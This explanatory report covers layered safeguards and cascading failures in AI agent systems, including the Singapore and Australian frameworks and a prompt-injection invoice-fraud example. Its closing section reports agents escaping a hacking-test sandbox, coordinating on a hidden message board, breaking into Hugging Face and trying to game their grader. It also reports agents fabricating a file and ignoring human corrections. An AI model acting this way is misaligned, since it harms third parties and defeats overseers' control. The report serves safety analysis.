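# Layered, precautionary governance of AI agents and cascading failures

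## The basic ideas of layered safeguards and cascading failures

Layered governance of AI agents means placing several different safeguards around software that plans and acts with some independence, so that no single failure leads to harm. The safeguards include training the underlying model, limits on what the software may access, monitoring, human approval, ways of undoing damage, and law. Much of this governance is also precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity before anyone has proven it harmful, because the harm could be serious or irreversible. People disagree about how much suspicion of harm is enough to justify a restriction.

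For example, suppose a drinks wholesaler runs its warehouse with three agents. The stock agent reads "40 cartons of 12" on a delivery note as 40 bottles, and reports 40 bottles in stock when there are 480. The ordering agent, instructed to keep 480 on hand, orders 440 more. The payment agent pays the invoice because it comes from a known supplier, is below the agent's spending limit, and has a matching order number. The firm now has nearly twice the stock it wanted, though nobody attacked the system and the ordering and payment agents followed their instructions.

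### Agents and the links between them

Each of the three is an agent as defined in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian industry department. An agent in this sense is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that runs in a loop. It plans how to make progress on a task, acts through the tools available to it, observes the outcome, and repeats. Software that sends a model one question and uses the one answer is not an agent under this definition because it has no such loop. The report cautions that the word "plans" describes output that would go with planning in a person, and does not imply that the agent has understanding or intent.

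A model on its own produces only text. The harness, the software around the model, turns that text into actions such as a database query or a bank transfer, feeds the results back to the model, and controls which tools, permissions and network connections it can use. (Reid and colleagues treat the part that supplies tools and memory as a separate component, the scaffold.) Many safeguards sit in the harness because it limits what the model can do, whatever text the model writes. For example, the model can't move money if the harness gives it no connection to the bank.

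The warehouse is a multi-agent system, meaning it has two or more agents that can affect each other's information or actions. They can be linked by a message, a structured request from one program to another, or just a file that both read and write. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and concluded that firms rarely connect agents deliberately, except in coding tools that start several worker agents in parallel. But they also observed that agents working for different employees may interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases, so a company can have a multi-agent system without having decided to build one.

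### Wrong goals and missing authority

Goal misalignment means an agent pursues something other than what the people responsible for it intended. An unauthorised action is one outside the authority those people gave the agent, whatever the cause. The two terms often appear together, but either problem can occur without the other.

Suppose the firm tells the ordering agent to prevent empty shelves, and the agent fills three rented warehouses with bottles while staying within its budget. The agent is misaligned, even though it has acted entirely within its authority. Now suppose the agent orders sensible quantities but, finding its own account locked, logs in with a manager's password to get a delivery out on time. It is pursuing the goal the firm wanted, but the login is unauthorised. The misread delivery note in the original example was a plain error, involving neither misalignment nor unauthorised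 action, and it did damage because of where it spread.

Both problems can have the same cause. Reid and colleagues identify a "specification-execution gap" between what a person meant by an instruction and how the agent interpreted it while running, and they list acting outside authorisation among its results. In *Looking Forward*, a chapter on agent reliability, Xing and Lin (2025) describe the same gap in terms of goals, saying that a system may take an ambiguous instruction literally and do something technically correct but contrary to what the user wanted.

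The remedies differ, though. A permission check can block the borrowed password, but it would not stop the three warehouses' orders, which were all permitted. Permissions can also fail in a way specific to systems of agents, which security engineers call the confused deputy. An agent without the right to do something asks an agent that has it, and the second agent treats the request as already approved. Every permission check passes, even though nobody with authority agreed to the act.

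### Cascades and common causes

In a cascading failure, a failure in one part of a connected system causes failures in others. Power grids are the classic example. When a line fails, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, which may then overload. Xing and Lin argue that systems built on AI agents are increasingly exposed to cascading failures. They describe such a system as a stack, with hardware and system software at the bottom, models and data in the middle, and agents at the top. Errors can pass sideways from agent to agent, or up and down the stack. They expect upward cascades to be more likely because the upper levels depend on the lower ones. They base their argument on how the systems are built, not on data about how often they fail.

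Failures usually spread between agents as false statements. Reid and colleagues describe a chain in which one agent accepts another's mistaken output as input, often with broader consequences at each step. In the warehouse example, the misreading alone cost nothing, but the order created an obligation and the payment moved money.

In a common-cause failure, several parts or safeguards fail together because they share a weakness, not because one failure causes the next. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, the shared weakness was exposure to the same tsunami. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the plant's engineered systems held up well even beyond the conditions they had been designed for, but the single-failure criterion, a rudimentary form of layered protection, proved inadequate. It only requires a safety system to keep working when any one component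 fails, and the tsunami disabled many at once.

Agents are prone to failing at the same time because firms run many copies of the same one. If the wholesaler has ten warehouses, each with its own stock agent built on the same model, all ten may misread "40 cartons of 12" on the same morning without exchanging any messages. Using different models might prevent this, but cutting the links between the agents would not. In a cascade, where one agent's error spreads to others, cutting the links generally matters more than using different models.

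Real failures can combine a common cause with a cascade. Reid and colleagues describe two ways agents can reach false consensus, in which they agree on a wrong claim and reinforce it among themselves. Agents may make the same mistake separately because they share an underlying model, which is a common cause. Or they may defer to what other agents have already stated, so the error cascades from one to the next.

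### Where the idea of layers comes from

Defence in depth is the use of several safeguard layers so that no single failure leads to harm. *Defense in Depth*, a short history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the phrase to the French and German armies of the First World War, which dug deep systems of connected trenches so that an enemy who broke the front line would not break through altogether. The commission's use of the term has roots in the Manhattan Project. In a 1957 report, its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, explicitly reasoned that the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public unless "two additional lines of defense were also breached" (quoted in NRC, 2016).

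The international version of defence in depth came later. *Assessment of Defence in Depth* (Yllera, 2017), a set of training slides from the International Atomic Energy Agency, dates the first description of five levels of defence to 1988 and credits the Chernobyl accident with prompting a better definition. But *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) found that even within nuclear regulation, people had not always used or defined the term consistently.

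The best-known picture of the idea is the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), it began in a pub one evening in 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew a series of overlapping planes on a paper napkin and Reason put holes in them. The planes came directly from the principle of defence in depth in nuclear engineering. Rob Lee, an Australian air-accident investigator, later suggested the cheese, and the image reached a wide public when Reason used it in a medical journal.

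In *Human error*, Reason (2000) treats each safeguard as a slice of Swiss cheese. Some safeguards are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, some are people, and some are procedures. Every slice has holes, but unlike the holes in real cheese, they keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm. An accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment and a hazard passes through them all.

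Reason attributes the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually brief. In an extreme case, the operators at Chernobyl switched off successive safety systems. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and procedure writers build into the system, and they can lie dormant for years. Reason thought latent conditions were the better target because an organisation can find and fix them before an accident, whereas the exact form of the next active failure is hard to foresee. In the warehouse example, the latent condition is a design that let a quantity be passed on without its unit.

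### Four kinds of control

Reid and colleagues sort layers by where they act on the path from a risky condition to a failure to the resulting harm. A prevention control acts before the failure, either on the risky condition or on the mechanism that turns it into a failure. An example would be a delivery form with separate fields for cartons and bottles per carton. A recovery control acts once the failure is under way, by detecting it and limiting its effects. For example, the wholesaler might hold every large order for an hour, during which anyone can cancel it.

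Assurance means checking that those controls work. The firm could plant a false stock figure and see whether the hold catches it. Foundational controls are the infrastructure the rest depend on, mainly identities for agents and logs of what they did. Without them, the firm could see that it had too many bottles but not which agent first got the number wrong.

Inside one company, an engineer can often undo an error by restoring yesterday's records. But once money or data has crossed to another organisation, as Reid and colleagues point out, the sender cannot take it back alone, and any remedy has to wait for people and courts to act. Such errors call for precaution, because avoiding the harm depends almost entirely on preventing them.

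### The arithmetic of independent layers

The attraction of layers is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose three safeguards stand in front of the payment agent: a permission check, an automated monitor and a human approver. Each misses 10% of bad actions. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If a permission check, a monitor, and an approver each catch 90% of the bad actions that reach them, only 10 of 10,000 bad actions get past all three. A single safeguard would have to catch 99.9% of bad actions to do as well, and three mediocre safeguards are often much easier to build than one that is nearly perfect. But Xing and Lin warn that redundant checks use computing power and energy, and the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that added safety devices can make a system more prone to accidents.

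Everything here rests on the word "independent". The formula that always holds is longer:

P(all miss) = P(check misses) × P(monitor misses, given that the check missed) × P(approver misses, given that both missed).

If the safeguards are independent, each one's miss rate is no higher for actions that have already got past the others, so the monitor still misses only 10% of the actions that fooled the permission check. If the safeguards share a blind spot, the share of actions that gets past all of them can be as high as 10%.

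In nuclear regulation, the NRC's *Defense-in-depth* calls for "multiple independent and redundant layers of defense", but requiring independence does not guarantee it. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whom Larouzee and Le Coze quote, objected that the Swiss cheese model simply assumes independent barriers and treats it as partly random whether the holes line up. Her objection is fair to the model's diagram but a little unfair to Reason's written account, because his latent conditions include understaffing and time pressure, which could plainly weaken several layers together. Larouzee and Le Coze defend the model as a drawing that helps people from different professions talk about accidents, and Reason conceded that no decisive experiment could refute it. That defence is reasonable, but it means that nobody can cite the model as evidence that layers work.

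AI agents give particular grounds for doubt. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may judge the same bad action acceptable. Human approvers who face too many requests begin to approve by rote, which Reid and colleagues call oversight saturation, and the approver's 10% figure then holds only when requests are few. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) notes that the Swiss cheese model emphasizes randomness rather than deliberate action. But an agent pursuing a misaligned goal may try one route after another until something works, so the holes need not line up by chance.

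Independence is therefore an assumption to test. The test is simple in principle. It involves showing the approver the bad actions that the monitor missed and counting how many the approver also misses. If the approver misses about 10% of them, multiplying the two miss rates is valid, at least for actions of that sort, but it isn't valid if the approver misses far more.

### Stacks on one agent, barriers between agents

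All three safeguards in that calculation examine the same act by the same agent, so they form a stack. The original mistake would pass all of them. The payment is within the agent's permissions, the monitor finds a known supplier and a matching order, and the human approver sees a routine invoice. Each safeguard correctly finds that the payment is proper for the order. The fault is two steps earlier, in a number that nobody checked when the stock agent passed it to the ordering agent.

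A barrier on a link, by contrast, is meant to keep one agent's error from becoming another agent's premise. Xing and Lin propose checkpoints where a model's output must pass certain checks before a planning agent relies on it, and where a very uncertain output goes to a person or triggers a fallback. Suppose each agent passes its conclusions to three others, and the check on each link lets half of the false ones through. One error then produces 1.5 new errors on average, those produce 2.25, and the fault grows. If the check lets only a quarter through, the average is 0.75 and the fault tends to die out. This assumes the same rate on every link, which also needs testing. We can't infer that average from a stack's success rate against bad payments, so evidence that safeguards stop bad acts by one agent isn't evidence that they stop faults from spreading.

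Different errors need different barriers. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in ordinary prose, the booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions about travellers, and the contractor gets a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot must instead complete a form with fields for departure airport and cabin class, the booking cannot proceed until someone supplies the missing facts. Such a form catches missing information, but a form whose only field was "bottles in stock" would not have caught the wholesaler's mistake, because 40 is a valid entry. The link would also need a check against another record, such as last week's count less the week's sales.

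## The Singapore and Australian frameworks for AI agents

In 2026 the governments of Singapore and Australia each published detailed but non-binding advice on AI agents. Singapore's framework is a guide for any organisation that deploys them. The Australian report focuses on agents that interact with one another, including those run by different organisations.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which digital minister Josephine Teo launched in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry, MDDI, described it in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) as the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world. Compliance is voluntary, but according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, organisations remain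 legally accountable for what their agents do, whether they developed the agents or use someone else's.

The risks the framework addresses include erroneous actions, unauthorised actions and disruption to connected systems. A payment agent acts erroneously if it pays the wrong amount, and without authorisation if it pays a supplier nobody approved. Disruption to connected systems is broader than a cascade between agents, because a single agent can cause it. For example, a stock agent could slow down the tills by querying the sales database thousands of times a minute. Computer Weekly also listed automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too readily, among the risks.

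The advice covers four areas, the first of which is work before deployment. An organisation should judge the risk of an agent's actions by their scope, their reversibility, and the agent's autonomy. IMDA suggests limiting the agent's access to tools and external systems at the planning stage, and making sure that people can trace and control what it does. In the earlier example of the drinks wholesaler, the payment agent would rank as risky because the firm may never recover money sent to a stranger. The advice is precautionary because the agent would get tight limits on its first day, before it had made any mistake.

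A ranking like this, based on an agent's own actions, can understate the harm the agent could do if other agents act on its output. The wholesaler's stock agent looks harmless on all three measures because it only reads delivery notes and reports a number that anyone can correct, but its misreading led to the surplus order.

The second area is human accountability. MDDI stressed that people are ultimately accountable for agents, so blaming the agent is no defence. The third is technical controls. In the Australian report, Reid and colleagues cite the Singapore framework for several of these. One is to give each agent its own identity in the company's access system, so that it does not use an employee's login. Another is taint tracing, in which software tags each piece of data with its origin and keeps the tag attached at every later stage. If the figure of 40 bottles had carried a tag with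 the delivery note's number, someone investigating the surplus could have gone straight to the note.

The fourth area concerns users. According to Rahmat Lim's *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an organisation should at least tell users what the agent can do, what data it can access, and what they are responsible for. The organisation should also consider training employees to oversee the agent.

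IMDA published the second edition of its framework, version 1.5, on 20 May 2026. The additions cover multi-agent systems, third-party agents and automation bias, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). They draw on feedback from more than 60 companies and include case studies involving PwC, Tencent, Workday and Google, as reported in MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026).

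The case studies are the framework's main practical evidence. They give organisations examples to follow when putting the recommendations into practice, according to *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, by Rajah & Tann, a law firm whose head of technology contributed to the new edition. Such examples can show that a control is workable in a real company, but showing that it reduces failures would require comparing the company's agents with similar agents without the control.

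### Three tiers of control

Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents by who has the power to apply a control. They define three tiers, based on the least amount of common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent and can apply any control on its own authority. Most systems inside companies belong to this tier, including help-desk agents that reset passwords and agents trialled by the telecoms company Telstra to detect outages and move important network applications to healthy hardware. Renting a model from an AI company does not change the tier, because the vendor and its customer are jointly deploying one agent.

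Under *federated governance*, several organisations put agents into a shared environment and agree on rules. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow a common framework. Each organisation governs its own agents, and an agreement between the organisations can define terms, assign liability and require joint tests. The shared infrastructure, which a marketplace operator might run, can enforce message formats, check identities and suspend an agent. Something close to this already exists at Walmart, where agents from the company Pactum negotiate with suppliers within set limits, although people still negotiate for the suppliers.

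In *open environments*, no central authority exists. An organisation controls only its own agents, and the safest assumption is that any other agent may be hostile. It can limit its agent to a few narrow functions, such as answering questions from a product catalogue, or give the agent more freedom and rely on voluntary schemes for checking other agents' identities and reputations. The Australian report describes these schemes as largely immature.

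Agents in this tier may also depend on tools that other agents wrote. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute on servers that provide tools to agents, which found that the share showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. If one of those tools quietly copies data passing through it, there may be no review board to remove it.

A system's tier depends on where an organisation chooses to deploy it, not on how capable its agents are. But a company can misjudge its system's tier. Reid and colleagues warn that a system designed for human suppliers or customers may still look like a single-company system after a supplier starts using an agent. The company is then connected to an agent it does not govern, though it has changed nothing itself.

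### How errors spread inside one company

Cascades can happen even in the first tier, where one company owns everything. Reid and colleagues name three conditions that make them more likely:

- **Free-text handoffs.** Agents pass each other ordinary prose, which gives a mistake many ways to look like a valid message.
- **A shared model.** The second agent is less likely to notice a mistake that its own model would also have made.
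- **No check against the overall task.** Each agent does its own piece correctly, but nothing compares the final result with what the user originally asked for.

There is reasonably good evidence that these problems occur. Reid and colleagues cite Cemri and colleagues, who found that miscoordination between agents accounted for roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems. For example, agents withheld information, failed to ask for clarification, or did something other than what their stated reasoning implied. Reid and colleagues also cite an experiment by Barrak in which later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors made earlier in a pipeline.

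Each of the three conditions has a matching prevention control. Structured handoffs replace prose with forms like the one for the trip to Sydney. System-level verification compares the final output with the user's original request. Model diversity means using different models or prompts for different agents, especially where one agent checks another's work.

The report adds two recovery controls. An anomaly check examines what one agent passes to the next. It uses either fixed rules, such as a maximum order size, or a separate model that flags implausible outputs. Rollback restores the agents to an earlier saved state. It works only if the firm saved that state before the error and finds the error before something irreversible happens.

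Reid and colleagues also suggest that a firm first consider whether it needs an agent at all. If the steps of a task are always the same, an ordinary program can call a language model at one fixed point, for example to extract the total from an invoice, without letting the model choose the next step. This removes some ways for a cascade to start, but it also gives up the flexibility that makes agents attractive.

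One control is rarely enough, as an incident in AI Village shows. AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies have their own computers and share a group chat and file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 referred to a non-existent contact list of 93 people. When asked to look it up, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Every agent that later found the file took it as proof that the list was real.

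The four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them that it did not exist. One tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox. Each agent had lost more than eight hours by the time a person ended the search. The false belief spread even though the models came from different companies. Reid and colleagues conclude that model diversity can weaken a cascade without preventing it.

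The file did more damage than any single message because it let the other agents find one agent's invention for themselves. A better safeguard would have been to record who created each shared file and on what evidence. An agent that found the list could then have seen that Claude Sonnet had made it minutes after the request, with no source. The agent might not have used that information, though, since these agents ignored people who told them the truth.

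Reid and colleagues present the report's controls only as options that could in principle address each failure, and leave the choice to the deploying organisation. Much of the research they cite measures how often agents fail rather than how much a control helps. They also note that companies discover many failures internally and never report them. Pre-deployment tests can't fully make up for this, because they use simplified simulations that may not resemble the system in use.

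### A false change of bank details

An invoice fraud is a useful test of these layers. Suppose the wholesaler owns the bottling plant that supplies it, so one firm governs all the agents. A fraudster hides an instruction in an email to the plant. The plant's billing agent follows it and falsely tells the wholesaler's payment agent that the plant has changed banks and that the $18,000 now due should go to a new account. The payment agent enters the new account in a supplier record that nine other warehouses also use.

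**Training.** A model trained to resist hidden instructions might have ignored the fraudster's email, which would have stopped the fraud. The payment agent has a harder job because it receives an ordinary business message from a familiar sender. Reid and colleagues observe that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever gives them an instruction.

**Permissions** help only if someone wrote them with bank details in mind. A rule that lets the agent pay approved suppliers up to $25,000 would allow the payment, but one that lets it read the supplier record and not edit it would block the change. Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of separation of duties, a long-standing practice in human organisations, so that no single agent can both initiate and approve an important action. The firm must also guard against a confused deputy, so any agent that can edit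 the record should check that someone with authority wants the change, whoever passes on the request.

**Structured handoffs.** A form would catch a request that does not name the employee who confirmed the change. But it would accept the fraudster's account number, which has the right number of digits and is a valid entry, like the 40 bottles.

**System-level verification.** The firm's aim was to pay the bottling plant, so a check on the final result should test whether the money is going there. Comparing the payment with the supplier record won't show this, because the payment agent has just changed that record and the two will match. The check needs a source that the false message could not have altered, such as the bank details in the original contract.

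Model diversity may not protect the payment agent, because the message is false and two different models can both read it correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. A second agent with a different model might have helped if the payment agent had misread a true message. Diversity would be more useful at the plant, where a second model might not have followed the hidden instruction.

A simple anomaly check could hold any payment to an account that has been on file for less than 30 days. This is probably the best automatic safeguard in the example, because it works without judging whether the message is honest. It will also hold payments after genuine account changes, so somebody has to investigate each held payment.

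**Human approval.** An approver who sees only "bottling plant, $18,000, invoice matched" will probably approve the payment, but may telephone the plant if the screen also shows that the account changed that morning. The design of the firm's approval screen matters as much here as how careful the approvers are.

**Recovery.** A two-day delay before payment helps only if someone discovers the fraud within those two days. The firm could make that more likely by sending notice of the change to the plant's accountant at an address already on file. Restoring last week's supplier record would remove the false account for all ten warehouses, but it would not recover money already sent.

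**Law.** Once the fraudster has the money, the firm must rely on its bank, the police and the courts. The law may also have deterred some fraudsters beforehand, but it can't deter the billing agent, which has nothing that a penalty could take away.

Most of these safeguards cover a single payment. The false account, however, is now in a record that ten warehouses use, and if each owes the plant $18,000, the possible loss is $180,000. The ten payments are almost identical, so a payment check that misses one may well miss them all, even if its overall success rate is 90%. A barrier on the shared record would be better because it would confine the error to one field of that record. The firm could mark the new account as unverified and block every agent from using it until an employee has confirmed it by telephone.

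### When the supplier runs the other agent

If the bottling plant is an independent company, as suppliers usually are, the fraud is the same but the wholesaler no longer governs the billing agent. The table applies Reid and colleagues' three tiers to this example.

| Safeguard | One firm runs both agents | Two firms share rules | No shared rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the agents together | The firm can do it whenever it likes | The agreement can require it | The wholesaler can test only against imitations it builds itself |
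| Message format | The firm chooses it | The agreement sets it, and the platform can enforce it | The wholesaler can reject bad messages but cannot impose a format |
| Tracing the false account number | The firm reads both agents' logs | Each side keeps signed records for a joint investigation | The wholesaler has only its own logs |
| Stopping the billing agent | The firm shuts it down | The supplier or the platform can suspend it | The wholesaler can only block its messages |
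| Deciding who bears the loss | The firm bears it | The agreement can assign liability | The parties negotiate or go to court |

Shared rules leave some gaps. Suppose the agreed form has a field labelled "account confirmed" and the billing agent enters "yes". In the supplier's system, "yes" means that the number has passed a format check, but the wholesaler's agent takes it to mean that the supplier's finance director approved the change. Both agents have used the form correctly, and the wholesaler still pays the fraudster. Reid and colleagues call this semantic divergence and recommend that the agreement define the important terms as well as the fields.

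Digital signatures have a similar limit. A signature would correctly show that the message came from the supplier's billing agent, because the fraudster took control of that agent instead of impersonating it. Signed records are more useful after the event, because they show that the supplier vouched for a statement, even though they can't show that it was true, and that could decide who pays.

Authority can also go out of date while two companies' agents are dealing with each other. In an example from the Australian report, a buyer authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, the buyer realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, and closes a deal above the new limit. Within one company, a manager could cancel the order,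 but here the seller may already have shipped the goods, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

To prevent this, the agent should check its authority again just before it commits. Reid and colleagues also suggest that both agents first exchange a structured statement of the terms, and that the platform add a cooling-off period during which either company can withdraw. The cooling-off period requires the platform's cooperation, and an open environment may have no platform.

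The wholesaler keeps every safeguard that does not rely on the supplier's agent. It can still hold payments to new accounts, check the old contract, and call a phone number it had before the message arrived, but it can no longer stop the false message at its source. Because a supplier can start using an agent without announcing it, a cautious firm would design its payment checks as though every supplier already used one.

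### How much human approval can do

Several of these safeguards rely on a person to review requests, and reviewers have limited time. If the wholesaler's agents make 600 requests a day and each needs three minutes of review, the work takes 30 hours, or four employees working seven and a half hours each. If the firm assigns only one employee, that person has 45 seconds per request, and less with each agent the firm adds.

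The result is the oversight saturation that Reid and colleagues describe. Besides approving by rote, reviewers may stop forming their own view of the task, and over time they may lose the skills needed to judge the work. The firm may not notice, because bad approvals do no visible harm until a serious error occurs.

The mechanisms are well known, but the Australian report gives no figure for how often people approve agents' requests. Even a reliable figure would be hard to interpret, because a reviewer who approves 98% of requests may be careless or may be reviewing an agent that is right 98% of the time. It is more informative to measure how many bad requests the reviewer catches, which Reid and colleagues suggest doing by planting known errors among the real requests.

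Suppose the firm plants 20 false invoices. Reviewers with plenty of time catch 18, while reviewers with a normal day's workload catch seven. Of the second group's 13 misses, two would be due to how hard the errors are to see and 11 to the workload. The firm could fix most of the problem by giving reviewers fewer requests, whereas better training might achieve little.

To address overload, the report proposes a maximum number of reviews per person. When requests exceed it, the firm must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. This protects the quality of review but gives up some of the speed that was the reason for using agents.

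It may be better to ask people far less often. Reid and colleagues propose that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people review those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or uncertain. The invoice example strongly supports this. The wholesaler's agents make 600 requests a day, or about 150,000 in a working year. If the wholesaler has 2,000 suppliers and 5% of them change banks each year, an employee would have only 100 account changes to confirm, or about two telephone calls a week, and could spend 20 minutes on each.

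It is hard to decide which actions count as irreversible. Editing a supplier record is easy to undo, so a firm that sorted actions by reversibility alone would let the payment agent make the edit without review. The payment that follows can't be undone, but by then it looks like a routine payment to a known supplier, so the person needs to review the edit. Firms therefore have to classify an action by what other agents will do with the result, which is harder than judging the action alone. The longer list in the Australian report handles this case better, because the request for the edit came from outside and was unusual.

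Approval thresholds can also miss large payments that are split into smaller ones. If only payments above $25,000 need approval, an agent can pay $60,000 in three instalments of $20,000, whether because of a misaligned goal or because the supplier asked for instalments. A limit on total spending over a week would catch this.

People who see only rare and difficult cases may also fall out of practice. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a proportion of ordinary decisions for people, to keep them engaged and skilled. They also want reviewers to be able to pause a workflow, revoke an agent's access or undo its staged actions. A reviewer who can only approve or refuse one request at a time could reject the fraudulent payment at one warehouse but not stop the other nine.

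### The OWASP list and the Five Eyes guidance

Security specialists have approached the same problems by considering how systems can be attacked. OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, has published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications. It lists cascading failures as a separate entry, which means developers should address the spread of a fault separately from its cause. Reid and colleagues draw on the list when they advise checking authority at every privileged action, and cite it for the point that semantic divergence gives attackers an opening. In the invoice example, a fraudster who knew that the two companies understood "confirmed" differently could exploit the misunderstanding without breaking any of the form's rules. A list of risks is useful for deciding what to test, but it doesn't measure how much any safeguard reduces them.

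The most restrictive advice comes from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced that it and its partners had released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), the guidance is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents.

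PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the guidance's central recommendations, which are never to give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. IMDA's approach is more permissive because an organisation may give an agent a risky task if it first sets suitable limits. Under the Australian report, the organisation decides how much risk to accept.

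The agencies' reasoning is openly precautionary. In a passage quoted in AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. Because this argument rests on the lack of good evidence, it does not depend on proof that any particular safeguard works. Its weakness is that it does not define how mature the methods must be before organisations can relax the restrictions.

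Under a strict reading of this advice, the wholesaler's agent could match invoices to orders and prepare payments, but an employee would send the money. The firm would pay every honest invoice a little more slowly. It would also again rely on a person with 600 requests to review, unless it singled out the few payments where the bank account had changed.

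## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. Instead, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

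Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. A technical report by OpenAI covers events from April to late July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on what the agents did and wrote between 7 and 13 July. It was written by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

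### The test environment

The agents were working through ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a secret code, the flag, as proof. Some of the exercises are impossible because the flaw gives no way to reach the flag. OpenAI found 198 exercises that no model had ever solved in its internal tests.

Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct connection to the internet. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from its own installation of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. Many sandboxes shared this service, which had some access to the internet.

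OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained this model for persistence and collaboration between agents. Nearly all the other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

### Warnings from May to July

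The incident began in training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't reach. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later another agent, which was missing a protein database, deliberately left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents came across such notes on 13 May and began adding their own. They could do this without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

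By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using the message board to pool what they had learned. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time. On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A security tool raised an alarm the next day. The staff who investigated traced the activity to the test and to the message board but advised that the run did not have to stop.

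The agents continued until Artifactory failed under their traffic on 4 July. This time the responders discovered that someone had taken control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, built a fresh copy, withdrew the shared login from new runs and closed the routes the agents had used. The rebuild also erased the message board. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

### The attack and its discovery

Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw. By that night, they had a new main message board inside the rebuilt service. Three hours after the first message on the board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

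On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the web and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose internal data, and that afternoon another agent got a server to run its commands. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrative access across several clusters of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

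At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including leading coordinators of the attack. Nobody has publicly explained why. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. No safeguard at OpenAI is known to have ended the attack.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was affected. On 19 July a security alarm went off at OpenAI because agents in later tests were breaking into the company's own infrastructure. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym that day. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and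 of models derived from it.

### A check that did not exist

The agents didn't need Hugging Face to cheat. Within hours of setting up the main board, they had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any exercise without doing it. OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, so an agent could have submitted a calculated flag and received full marks.

However, the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they wrote in their chain of thought (the text a model produces while working out what to do) that the grader would also read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not built any such check, but because the agents expected one, they spent days looking for ways to make an illegitimate flag look legitimate and tried to learn exactly how the grader worked. Hugging Face seemed a promising place to look because it might hold records of earlier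 ExploitGym runs.

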